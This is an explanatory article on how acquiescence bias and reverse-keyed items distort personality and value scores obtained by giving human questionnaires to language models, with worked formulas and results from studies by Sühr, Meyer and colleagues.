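# Acquiescence bias and reverse-keyed items in language models' personality and value scores

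## How a questionnaire turns answers into trait scores

Respondents to a personality questionnaire rate how well statements such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted" describe them. People who agree with one usually disagree with the other. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues found in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) that large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often agree with both. Psychologists use the term acquiescence for a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. It matters because researchers now give models questionnaires written for people and treat the scores as measures of the models' personalities or values.

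Suppose a model answers both statements with a 4, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The first answer would suggest that it is fairly extraverted, while the second would suggest that it is fairly introverted and is therefore scored as a 2 on extraversion. The average is 3, the same score as someone who answered 3 to both. None of these numbers describes the model well, and which one a researcher gets depends on how many statements of each kind the questionnaire contains.

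### From answers to a score

The extraversion scale of the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of questionnaire items, includes the statements "Start conversations" and "Keep in the background". The respondent rates each from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"). The first item is forward-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates more of the trait, and the second is reverse-keyed, meaning that it indicates less. The scorer recodes reverse-keyed answers by subtracting them from 6, so that a high number always means more extraversion. Under the IPIP scoring rules, the scale score is then the sum of the answers. On these two items, where scores range from 2 to 10, someone who answers 5 and 2 gets 5 + 4 = 9, and a model that answers 4 and 4 gets 4 + 2 = 6, the midpoint.

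Whether an item is reverse-keyed depends on which end of the trait the scale is named for. "Worry about things" is reverse-keyed on the IPIP's emotional stability scale but would be forward-keyed on a neuroticism scale, which measures the same dimension from the other end. A reverse-keyed item doesn't have to contain "not". In *True or False?*, a study of Brazilian schoolchildren, Primi, De Fruyt and colleagues (2019) distinguish two ways to reverse an item. "I fulfill tasks I commit to" can become "I do not fulfill tasks I commit to" or "I have difficulties in fulfilling what I promised". They prefer the second kind because negations are harder to read. A balanced scale has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

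### Traits, factors and consistency

A trait is a lasting disposition that nobody observes directly and that supposedly causes the answers to a set of items. Extraversion, on this view, is the reason why the same person starts conversations and does not keep in the background. To check the supposition, researchers collect answers from many respondents and look at which items go together. A factor is a dimension that they infer from those correlated answers. The simplest model for one item is

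*x* = λ*w* + ε

where *x* is the answer, *w* the respondent's position on the factor, ε everything else that affects the answer, and λ the factor loading. The loading says how strongly, and in which direction, the item goes with the factor. With both *x* and *w* on a standardised scale, it can be read as a correlation. "Start conversations" should have a large positive loading on an extraversion factor. "Keep in the background" should have a large negative one before recoding, and both should sit near zero on every other factor.

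Internal consistency is how far the items of a scale vary together. The usual summary is Cronbach's alpha, which, for *k* items with an average correlation *r* between them after recoding, equals

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The IPIP reports an average correlation of 0.40 among the ten items of its short extraversion scale, which gives an alpha of 0.87. Two items with the same correlation would give an alpha of only 0.57, so a high alpha partly reflects the number of items. Researchers commonly treat 0.7 as acceptable. Alpha does not measure why the items vary together. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, point out that a response bias can produce the same effect as a shared trait.

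Comparing two groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to the trait in the same way in both groups. Sühr and colleagues illustrate this with samples from Boston and San Francisco. If a Bostonian and a San Franciscan are equally extraverted, they should be equally likely to give any particular answer to "Start conversations". If a model replaces the San Franciscan and its answers run a point higher because it tends to agree, a 4 from the model does not mean the same thing as a 4 from the person, and ranking one against the other is a mistake.

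### The questionnaires

Most of the research on models uses the Big Five, which describes personality along five dimensions: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Several inventories measure them. The research on values relies mainly on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory and his Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), whose revised version is the PVQ-RR.

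| Questionnaire | What it measures | Items | Keying |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPIP 50-item markers | Big Five | 50 | 26 forward, 24 reverse |
| IPIP-NEO-300 | Big Five, with six narrower facets each | 300 | 40–60% reverse for each trait |
| BFI-44 (Big Five Inventory) | Big Five | 44 | Both directions |
| BFI-2 (its successor) | Big Five, with three facets each | 60 | Balanced |
| PVQ-RR | Schwartz's 19 values | 57 | All forward |

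The 50-item markers have nearly equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items overall, but the balance varies considerably by trait. Extraversion has five of each, emotional stability has two forward-keyed and eight reverse-keyed, and intellect (the IPIP's version of openness) has seven forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed.

Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as self-direction and stimulation, support each other, and values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. The PVQ-RR measures each value with three short portraits of people, and respondents rate how similar each person is to them on a scale from 1 to 6. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for benevolence, which describes someone who finds it important to look after family, friends and others close to them.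 No portrait describes someone to whom this is unimportant. The scoring instructions for two brief scales in the same format, *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, accordingly involve no recoding. A respondent who answers "like me" to all 57 portraits therefore gets a high raw score on all 19 values. High scores on conflicting values hint at a problem, but less strongly than agreement with both an item and its reverse would, since a person can sincerely care about both independence and following rules.

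### Acquiescence in people

Jon Krosnick's 1999 review *Survey Research* put the average size of acquiescence among people at about 10%, based on several kinds of evidence. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion, while 42% disagreed with its opposite. Across seven, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. In another eight, the share of people who agreed with a statement was 14 percentage points higher than the share who chose the same view when the question also offered the alternative. These differences in shares of people or answers do not translate directly into points on a 1-to-5 scale, which some research on language models uses to express the bias.

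Answers to "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing" should have a strong negative correlation, but the average correlation for such pairs was only −0.22 across more than 40 studies.

Krosnick discusses three explanations for acquiescence. Psychologists have mostly held that some people are agreeable in general, while sociologists have mostly held that respondents defer to a researcher of higher status. Krosnick himself argues that answering carefully takes effort. People start by looking for reasons to agree, and those who are tired or uninterested stop before they consider reasons to disagree. Findings on age and ability fit this last explanation reasonably well. Primi and colleagues cite evidence that people differ far more in acquiescence at age 10 than at age 20, and that acquiescent adults score slightly lower on measures of cognitive ability and education.

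Acquiescence, the tendency to agree whatever the content, is one kind of directional response bias, which is a tendency towards one end of the scale or one labelled option regardless of content. Favouring high numbers is not always acquiescence, because some scales use low numbers for agreement. In the version of Schwartz's Human Values Scale that the German social-science institute GESIS documents, 1 means "very much like me", so a respondent who favours high numbers would reject every portrait. Social desirability bias does depend on content, because it is a tendency to choose the answer that makes the respondent look good. Someone who wants to look kind will agree with "Sympathize with others' feelings" and disagree with "Insult people", as a kind person would, whereas an acquiescent respondent will lean towards agreeing with both.

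Test makers added reverse-keyed items partly to keep respondents attentive. The IPIP recommends alternating forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items so that respondents consider the content of each item instead of giving the same answer throughout. Primi and colleagues add that reverse-keyed items cover the low end of a trait, and that without them researchers cannot measure an individual respondent's acquiescence. If every item is forward-keyed, a very extraverted person and someone who strongly agrees with any statement can give identical answers.

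Reverse-keyed items often correlate poorly with the rest of their scale, and in factor analyses they sometimes form a separate factor. Some researchers conclude that these items confuse people and that all items should be keyed in the same direction. Primi and colleagues reply that acquiescence produces this pattern, because it pushes answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in the same direction while the trait pushes them in opposite directions. If so, dropping the reverse-keyed items improves the statistics but leaves the bias in the scores. In their data from 12,987 pupils, scales made only of reverse-keyed items predicted language and mathematics test results almost twice as well as scales made only of forward-keyed items. This favours their explanation, since items that merely confused pupils would be unlikely to predict test results so well.

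### Giving a questionnaire to a model

A person filling in a questionnaire remembers their earlier answers, but with a model, the researcher decides whether earlier answers are visible. Meyer and colleagues, in their main condition, put each item in a fresh conversation so that no answer could influence another. Rozen and colleagues put all 57 portraits into a single prompt. Sühr and colleagues tried the BFI-2 both ways, with each item alone and with all previous items and answers in view. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) describes another variant, which starts with a random answer to a random question and then chooses each new answer by which one the model assigns the highest probability, given the history so far. When earlier answers are visible, a model can make later ones fit them, so consistency within a conversation is weaker evidence of a trait than consistency across separate conversations.

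Researchers also choose how to read the answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers can let the model write its answer and record the number, or they can look at the probabilities directly. Meyer and colleagues recorded written answers, using software that forces open-weight models, those whose internal parameters anyone can download, to output one of the valid options. For Llama 2, Sühr and colleagues took the probabilities of the tokens for the answer options and rescaled them to add up to 1. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they recorded the written answer and counted any unusable reply as a 3, which pulls scores towards the middle. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) also uses probabilities, but scores a model by those it assigns to various replies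 to realistic situations instead of to questionnaire answers.

A model can answer a questionnaire in its default state, with no assigned character, but many researchers assign it a persona, a description of a character that it must answer as. One persona in the Sühr study is a vegan who practises yoga daily and works in marketing. Rozen and colleagues tried several types, including names, demographic details, and a "value anchor" that tells the model to answer as a person who holds a particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws.

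According to the IPIP's guidance, most choices about how to present a questionnaire, such as item order and the number of answer options, make little difference when people answer it. Language models are more sensitive to presentation. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 small open-weight models two personality questionnaires and varied parts of the prompt without changing its meaning. In most of the models, rewording the task instruction or changing the symbols for the answer options changed the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the item did. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not fully apply to the largest systems.

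### Models, personas and runs as respondents

A model in its default state produces one completed questionnaire, and researchers can't calculate correlations between items from a single respondent. Factor loadings and Cronbach's alpha depend on those correlations, so they require many respondents who differ. Researchers have drawn such respondents from three sources.

Meyer and colleagues treat each of 56 models as one respondent. A correlation between items then shows whether models that more readily claim to start conversations also tend to deny keeping in the background. This is the closest parallel to a sample of people, and it suits comparisons between models.

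Other studies have one model answer as many personas. Sühr and colleagues collected 100 completed questionnaires per setting, and Rozen and colleagues collected 300 per prompt. The differences between the personas' answers come from the descriptions the researchers supplied, so the factors show how the model portrays different people. A clean five-factor result would be evidence that the model imitates people well, but it would not show that the model itself is extraverted or has any position on extraversion.

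The remaining option is to repeat the questionnaire with the same model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports 30 runs of every item, and *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) describes repeated runs in both Chinese and English. Under a fixed prompt, runs differ mainly because the model picks each token partly at random, and researchers adjust this randomness with a setting called temperature. Repetition is a fair test of how steady the answers are, but a model with a steady habit of agreeing would also give steady answers. Repeated runs can also vary too little to analyse. When Sühr and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without personas, the models gave the same answer to most items every time, even at a temperature of 1.

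It is unsettled whether a model is one individual or a population of possible respondents, and Sühr et al. and Meyer et al. both leave the question open. The choice changes what the statistics mean. For example, an alpha of 0.9 describes how a model plays its characters when it is computed across that model's personas, but how models differ from one another when it is computed across 56 models.

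## How a tendency to agree changes a score

Meyer and colleagues treat each answer to a questionnaire item as a sum of separate influences:

*x* = *m* + *k*(θ − *m*) + *b* + ε

The answer is *x*, and *m* is the midpoint of the answer scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. θ is the respondent's trait level in the same units, so someone with a θ of 4 would answer 4 to forward-keyed items if nothing else affected the answers. The keying, *k*, is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one (unlike the *k* in the formula for alpha, which is the number of items). The directional response bias, *b*, is positive for a respondent who leans towards agreeing and negative for one who leans towards disagreeing. The noise, ε, is everything else that affects a single answer.

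Reverse-keying an item flips the sign of the trait's effect on the answer but doesn't change the effect of the bias. A respondent with a θ of 4 is one point above the midpoint, which adds a point to the answer to "Start conversations" and subtracts a point from the answer to "Keep in the background". A bias *b* of 0.5 adds half a point to both answers.

Psychologists have used similar models for people since at least 1991. *A New Model for Acquiescence* (Plieninger and Heck, 2018) describes the usual form, which has one factor for the trait and a second, for acquiescence, that affects every item equally.

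### Separating trait from bias

If a model has an extraversion of 3.4 and a bias of 0.8, and it answers enough items for the noise to average out, its mean answer to forward-keyed items is 3 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 4.2. Its mean answer to reverse-keyed items, before recoding, is 3 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 3.4. Both means are above the midpoint, so the model agrees on average both that it is extraverted and that it is introverted.

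With *F* for the raw forward mean and *R* for the raw reverse mean, the general version is

*F* = θ + *b*
*R* = 2*m* − θ + *b*

Subtracting *R* from *F* removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. Rearranging gives an estimate of each, which the hats mark:

θ̂ = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2
*b̂* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

In the example, θ̂ = 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4 and *b̂* = (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8, the values it started with.

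The estimates are harder to interpret when a respondent ignores the items. A model that answers 4 to everything gets a *b̂* of 1 and a θ̂ of 3, and it would get the same θ̂ if it answered 2 to everything, so the 3 contains no information about extraversion. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave a single answer to all 300 items. A large *b̂* usually reveals the problem, but a model that answers 3 throughout gets a *b̂* of 0 and looks just like an unbiased respondent with an average level of the trait.

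Sühr and colleagues use a different measure, which they call agree bias. They recode the reverse-keyed answers and subtract their mean from the mean of the forward-keyed answers. Recoding turns *R* into 2*m* − *R*, which is θ − *b*, so

agree bias = (θ + *b*) − (θ − *b*) = 2*b*

The agree bias in the example is therefore 1.6. The largest value that Sühr and colleagues found was 1.5, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.75.

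The equivalence is exact only for a single trait. Sühr and colleagues pool all 50 items of the IPIP markers. The share of reverse-keyed items varies by trait, and most of the emotional stability items are reverse-keyed. Suppose a respondent with no bias scores 2 on emotional stability and 4 on the other four traits. The forward-keyed items average 3.85 and the recoded reverse-keyed items average 3.33, so the calculated agree bias is about 0.5 when it should be 0. The error would be much smaller for a respondent with similar levels on all five traits. Computing *b̂* for each trait separately, as Meyer and colleagues do, avoids it.

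### How the mix of items changes the score

A scale made only of forward-keyed items gives the example model a score of θ + *b* = 4.2. One made only of reverse-keyed items gives it θ − *b* = 2.6 after recoding. If a share *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, the average score is

(1 − *p*)(θ + *b*) + *p*(θ − *b*) = θ + *b*(1 − 2*p*)

The bias cancels out when *p* is one half. Otherwise it raises the score if most items are forward-keyed and lowers it if most are reverse-keyed. The table applies the formula to a model with a trait level of 3.4 and a bias of 0.8 on every scale.

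| Scale | Share reverse-keyed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All forward-keyed | 0 | 4.20 |
| IPIP 50-item intellect (3 of 10) | 0.30 | 3.72 |
| Three of eight items reverse-keyed | 0.375 | 3.60 |
| Balanced, such as IPIP 50-item extraversion | 0.50 | 3.40 |
| IPIP 50-item emotional stability (8 of 10) | 0.80 | 2.92 |
| All reverse-keyed | 1 | 2.60 |

The model has the same level of intellect and emotional stability here, but its scores on those two scales of the questionnaire differ by 0.8 points. A reader would conclude from these scores that the model is intellectually curious and slightly anxious. The difference comes entirely from the keying, and Meyer and colleagues warn that a researcher could manufacture a profile this way by choosing mostly forward-keyed or mostly reverse-keyed items.

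On a questionnaire with no reverse-keyed items, such as the PVQ-RR, every raw score includes all of *b*, and researchers cannot estimate *b* because there is no *R*.

A balanced scale removes the bias from the total score but not from the individual answers. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* illustrates this in human respondents. The balanced scale scores control for acquiescence automatically, but modeling the individual items adequately still required an acquiescence factor.

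### Comparing many respondents

The estimators work on one respondent at a time, but researchers often want to know whether differences between respondents reflect the trait or the bias. Meyer and colleagues answer this by correlating *F* with *R* across respondents.

More extraverted respondents have a higher *F* and a lower *R*, so differences in the trait push the correlation down. More acquiescent respondents have a higher *F* and a higher *R*, so differences in bias push it up. Writing σ² for a variance, which measures how much respondents differ on something, the covariance of the two means is

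Cov(*F*, *R*) = σ²<sub>*b*</sub> − σ²<sub>θ</sub>

A negative correlation therefore means that respondents differ more in the trait than in bias, and a positive one means the opposite. If trait and bias are independent, *F* and *R* both have a variance of σ²<sub>*b*</sub> + σ²<sub>θ</sub>, apart from noise. Dividing the covariance by that variance gives the correlation ρ, and rearranging gives the bias share, the proportion of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

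bias share = σ²<sub>*b*</sub> / (σ²<sub>θ</sub> + σ²<sub>*b*</sub>) = (1 + ρ)/2

A correlation of −1 gives a share of 0%, a correlation of 0 gives 50%, and a correlation of +0.6 gives 80%. Meyer and colleagues put the share at 9–16% among people and 81–90% among language models.

Noise makes the two groups look more alike than they are, because it pulls the correlation towards zero and the share towards 50%. The effect is largest when *F* and *R* are each based on one item. Krosnick's average correlation of −0.22 between opposite statements would give people a bias share of 39%, but noise probably makes that figure far too high. Meyer and colleagues average the answers to at least 24 items of each kind for every trait, which makes the effect of noise negligible.

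A bias that all respondents share does not affect the correlation. If every model had a *b* of 0.8, every *F* and *R* would be 0.8 too high. Adding a constant does not change a correlation, so ρ would stay at −1 (leaving noise aside) and the bias share would be zero. Yet every model would score 0.8 points too high on a forward-keyed scale, so any comparison with unbiased people would be wrong, even though the models would be ranked correctly. Cross-national surveys have the same problem. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of European survey answers, cites evidence that acquiescence is higher in Spain, Italy and Greece than in France, Germany and England, and such a difference can be mistaken for a difference in attitudes.

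Acquiescence can also vary widely between respondents when its average is close to zero. *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills* reports an average acquiescence index of 2.95 among Brazilian public-school students, on a scale with a midpoint of 3, so the average *b* is −0.05. But the standard deviation was 0.37. Two students with the same trait level, one a standard deviation above the average in acquiescence and the other a standard deviation below, would therefore score 0.74 points apart on a forward-keyed scale. A study of language models needs to report both the average of *b̂* and the bias share, because they measure different things.

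### When trait and bias are related

These results all depend on the model being roughly right, including its assumption that trait and bias are independent across respondents. The two estimators and the sign of the covariance do not need this assumption, because the terms that link trait and bias cancel, but the bias share does. If extraverted respondents also tend to be acquiescent, the formula exaggerates whichever source of differences is larger. For example, if the variance of the bias is three times that of the trait, the true bias share is 75%. A correlation of 0.5 between trait and bias would raise the calculated share to 78%, and a correlation of 0.8 would raise it to 85%. These errors are fairly small, and researchers can look for them by checking whether *F* and *R* have unequal variances.

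Misreading is a more serious problem because it can make trait differences look like bias. Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, simulated respondents who answer some negatively worded items as if they were positively worded. An extravert who misreads every negatively worded item might answer 4 to everything, and an introvert who does the same might answer 2. The estimators give both of them a θ̂ of 3, with a *b̂* of +1 for the extravert and −1 for the introvert, so the whole difference in extraversion appears in the bias estimate. In the simulations, the more items these respondents misread, the more closely their estimated bias followed their true trait level.

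A language model that overlooked the word "not" would also produce this pattern, and a researcher would mistake its trait for acquiescence bias. Meyer and colleagues checked for this by leaving out the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation. The resulting changes in the correlations between *F* and *R* ranged from −0.03 to +0.08, so overlooked negations explain little of their result.

### When the items are not opposites

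The model also assumes that a reverse-keyed item is the mirror image of a forward-keyed one. Elek, Cígler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* that this is often false. For example, a person of average height can reject both "I am tall" and "I am short" without bias or carelessness, because "tall" and "short", unlike "alive" and "dead", leave room in between. If this person answers 2 to both, θ̂ is correctly 3, but *b̂* is −1 even though the person has no bias. Very tall and very short people accept one statement and reject the other, so this error doesn't arise for them. The error is largest in the middle of the trait, and because it varies between respondents, it can also inflate the bias share.

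Negated items produce the opposite error. A person of average height can truthfully agree with both "I am not tall" and "I am not short", and so appear acquiescent.

Elek and colleagues also object more generally that researchers can call a pair of answers inconsistent only if they assume that the items mirror each other, so the inconsistency does not by itself show that the respondent made an error. They acknowledge that their proposals rest mainly on linguistic theory, and nobody has yet measured how much each kind of wording matters. The logic of the height example is still sound. A respondent can reasonably reject both "I am tall" and "I am short" but cannot reasonably agree with both, as long as the words refer to the same scale. A positive *b̂* from items without negations is therefore better evidence of bias than a negative one.

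Many personality items are looser opposites than that. A person who starts conversations at one party and keeps in the background at the next might agree mildly with both statements.

Strong wording can also distort both estimates. If the forward-keyed items are so extreme that every respondent answers them 0.4 points lower, θ̂ and *b̂* both fall by 0.2. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such differences between items. The error is the same for everyone, so it does not affect the correlation between *F* and *R*. Comparing a language model's *b̂* with that of people who answered the same items removes the error if the wording affects the model and the people in the same way.

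### When reverse-keyed items measure the trait less well

Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items can differ in how strongly they reflect the trait. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines for test makers, cites evidence that negatively worded items distinguish less well between people with different trait levels. Suppose a scale's reverse-keyed items reflect the trait half as strongly as its forward-keyed ones. An unbiased respondent with a trait level of 4.2 then has an *F* of 4.2 and an *R* of 2.4, instead of the 1.8 that equally strong items would give. The estimates are 3.9 for the trait and +0.3 for the bias. An unbiased respondent equally far below the midpoint gets a bias estimate of −0.3.

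The bias share is quite sensitive to how strongly the reverse-keyed items reflect the trait. A correlation of +0.7, which is typical of what Meyer and colleagues found for language models, gives a share of 85% by the formula. If the reverse-keyed items reflected the trait half as strongly as the forward-keyed ones, the true share would be about 76%. If they did not reflect it at all, the share would be 49%. The questionnaire would still be flawed in that last case, because half of its items would measure only bias. But the figure of 81–90% assumes that both kinds of items reflect the trait equally strongly when language models answer them, and the correlation alone is not enough to confirm this.

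### When the scale runs out

No respondent can answer higher than 5, so a model with a trait level of 4.6 and a bias of 0.8 averages 5 on forward-keyed items instead of 5.4. Its reverse-keyed answers average 2.2, which the limit doesn't affect. The trait estimate is then 4.4 instead of 4.6, and the bias estimate is 0.6 instead of 0.8. A model with a trait level of 1.4 and the same bias reaches the limit on the reverse-keyed items, and its trait estimate is 1.6. A balanced scale doesn't correct these errors, because the two halves no longer contain equal amounts of bias. The limit therefore makes strongly biased respondents appear both more moderate and less biased than they are.

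Acquiescence can also affect some items more than others. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* argues that this is likely in tests where people rate how correct a response is, because ratings of clearly incorrect responses bunch near the bottom of the scale.

### When the bias differs between items

Assuming a single *b* for all items is more convenient than plausible. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, which concerns a very short personality test, says that balanced keying removes acquiescence completely only if forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items attract it equally on average, and if it works in much the same way whether or not an item contains a negation. The paper calls these assumptions improbable. If the example model had a bias of 1.0 on forward-keyed items and 0.6 on reverse-keyed ones, *b̂* would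 still be 0.8, the average of the two. But θ̂ and the score on a balanced scale would both be 3.6, when the true trait level is 3.4. The error in the trait estimate is half the difference between the two biases.

Acquiescence may not be additive. Plieninger and Heck contrast the additive model, which they call a shift model, with a mixture model, in which a respondent agrees automatically with some items and answers the others according to their content. Under the shift model, acquiescence can move an answer from "strongly disagree" to "disagree", which is an odd effect for a tendency to agree. The shift model also makes habitual disagreement the exact opposite of habitual agreement, so measures of the two should have a strong negative correlation. Plieninger and Heck cite two studies of people that found correlations of +0.28 and −0.16. These results fit the shift model poorly, though Plieninger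 and Heck do not regard it as refuted.

If the mixture model is right, subtracting *R* from *F* no longer recovers the trait. Suppose a respondent with a trait level of 4 agrees automatically with 40% of the items, using 4 and 5 equally often, and answers the rest accurately. *F* is 4.2 and *R* is 3.0, so θ̂ is 3.6. For a respondent with a trait level of 2, θ̂ is 2.4. The true difference of 2 points has shrunk to 1.2, and balanced keying cannot restore it because the automatic answers replaced answers that would have carried information. Nieto and colleagues give a more extreme example with ten balanced items and possible totals from 10 to 40. Two respondents with true totals of 14 and 36 score 24 and 26 after agreeing with the five items that they should have rejected.

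Meyer and colleagues found biases toward both agreement and disagreement in language models, so automatic agreement cannot be the whole explanation. Some models would have to disagree automatically. The models' trait estimates also cluster near the midpoint. Under the additive model, this means that the models have moderate traits. Under a mixture model, the same estimates could come from models with pronounced traits that answer most items automatically.

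## How strongly language models agree with opposite statements

Sühr and colleagues first measured agree bias in language models in 2023. They gave the 50-item IPIP markers to OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and to the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, each in its default state. They compared the models' answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken the same questionnaire online. Their paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2025.

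People had an average agree bias close to zero. GPT-4 had an agree bias of 0.6, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each had 1.5. These correspond to a directional bias *b* of about 0.3 points for GPT-4 and 0.75 points for the other two models.

Sühr and colleagues compared these figures with the spread of agree bias among the human respondents. Fewer than 1 in 200 people had a bias as extreme as that of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of people, which is not statistically significant. Because the test treats a model as one more respondent, this result means that GPT-4 fell within the ordinary human range, not that it had no bias.

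GPT-4's figure is also the most open to doubt, because pooling the five traits can make an unbiased respondent with an uneven profile appear to have an agree bias of about 0.5. The most uneven profile the questionnaire allows would produce only about 1.1, so pooling alone cannot explain the other two models' scores of 1.5.

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Three models are too few to show how models in general differ. In 2026, Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to 56 models trained to follow instructions. Forty-six were open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, nearly all such models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. The other ten were proprietary models, available only through a developer's service, and included three versions of Anthropic's Claude and three of GPT-5.4. The researchers used the same item wording as an existing dataset of answers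 from 20,993 people. They set the temperature to zero so that each model always gave its most probable answer.

For each trait, the table gives the correlation between respondents' mean answers to forward-keyed items and their mean answers to reverse-keyed items. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in acquiescence bias.

| Trait | People | All 56 models | 51 models (without constant answers) |
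|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

People who agree more with statements like "I worry about things" tend to agree less with opposite statements like "I keep my cool", while models that agree more with the first kind tend to agree more with the second too. The bias shares of 81–90% among models and 9–16% among people are based on these correlations.

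The last column leaves out the five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items. Four of them have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the fifth has 30 billion. Their forward and reverse averages are necessarily identical, which raises the correlation regardless of how the other models behave. Without these five, the correlations fall by 0.06 to 0.10 and the bias shares fall to about 78–87%, so the result doesn't depend on them.

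The 95% confidence intervals are also far from the human values. Their lowest bound is +0.42 for the full set of models and +0.32 without the five. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the models as independent. Many of the models are different sizes of the same product, such as the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and share much of their training. But the human correlations are all around −0.7 or lower, so accounting for shared training is unlikely to widen the intervals enough to include them.

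Some models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and others tended to reject both. The correlations do not distinguish between these two tendencies.

### Larger and proprietary models

Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. Meyer and colleagues correlated the absolute value of each model's estimated bias with the logarithm of its parameter count. The correlations for the five traits ranged from −0.14 to −0.25, and none was statistically significant. Even a correlation of −0.25 would mean that model size accounts for only about 6% of the variation in bias. But with 46 models, a correlation has to reach about −0.29 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It also provides little evidence about open-weight models with more than 70 billion parameters, some of which are about ten times that size.

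The ten proprietary models were the most capable in the study, and they were less biased than the open-weight ones. The difference was statistically significant for agreeableness (*p* = 0.007) and neuroticism (*p* = 0.028), though only the agreeableness result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing five traits. Capability may not fully explain the difference, since developers also train proprietary models differently from open-weight ones. Meyer and colleagues also collected the two groups' answers differently, forcing the open-weight models to choose a valid option but letting the proprietary models write freely and extracting the number afterwards.

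The proprietary models' forward and reverse answers were also positively correlated, though more weakly than the open-weight models'. Ten models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If it were +0.3, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to +0.8, so the answers could reflect mostly the trait or almost entirely bias. The 81–90% bias share comes from a group made up largely of small open-weight models and is not a reliable estimate for leading models.

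### Scoring the same model in two ways

If a model had a stable profile that the questionnaire measured well, the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items would give it roughly the same scores after recoding. Meyer and colleagues checked this on 14 scales. Five measured the Big Five traits, and nine measured attitudes to risk. Of those nine, seven were questionnaire scales for impulsivity and sensation seeking, and two were tasks in which the respondent chooses between gambles.

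Under the additive model, the two scores differ by 2*b*. A language model with average extraversion and neuroticism and a bias of *b* = 0.5 therefore looks sociable and anxious on the forward-keyed items, but reserved and calm on the reverse-keyed ones.

Averaged over the 14 scales, the bias ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 across the models. The mean was 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open-weight ones, compared with 0.09 for the average human respondent. Because the scales use different answer formats, these figures are more meaningful as comparisons than as absolute values. Even leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 had noticeably different profiles depending on which items the researchers scored.

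In the gambling tasks, the bias is a preference for a label or position. The risky gamble is option A in some problems and option B in others. A respondent who likes risk should choose whichever letter marks the risky gamble, while one with a bias towards B will keep choosing B whatever the gambles are.

The models' bias was larger on the risk measures (0.51) than on personality (0.30). Meyer and colleagues suggest this is because the models' training data contain more about personality tests and how people answer them. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the design of the gambling tasks may have contributed. In one task, the position of the risky option changed along with whether the gambles involved gains or losses. People often take different risks with losses than with gains, so a model that does the same would appear to favour a label when it was responding to the content.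 This affects only one of the nine risk measures, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### Is the bias large, or are the models just similar?

The bias share is a ratio, so it can be high either because models differ a lot in bias or because they differ very little in the trait. Suppose bias has a standard deviation of 0.2 points among both people and models. If the trait has a standard deviation of 0.5 among people, the human bias share is 14%. If the trait has a standard deviation of 0.1 among models, their bias share is 80%. These shares are close to those Meyer and colleagues found, even though bias varies equally among the people and the models in this example.

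Models could plausibly have similar traits, because developers train them on overlapping collections of text and then teach most of them to be helpful and polite. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, found that larger open-weight models described themselves as more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable, and as less neurotic. Some of their scores were more extreme than those of typical people. Acquiescence alone probably doesn't explain this pattern. The study's Big Five questionnaire has more forward-keyed than reverse-keyed items for every trait, so a change in acquiescence would have moved neuroticism in the same direction as the other four traits. If the largest models share this profile, they differ little from one another in these traits.

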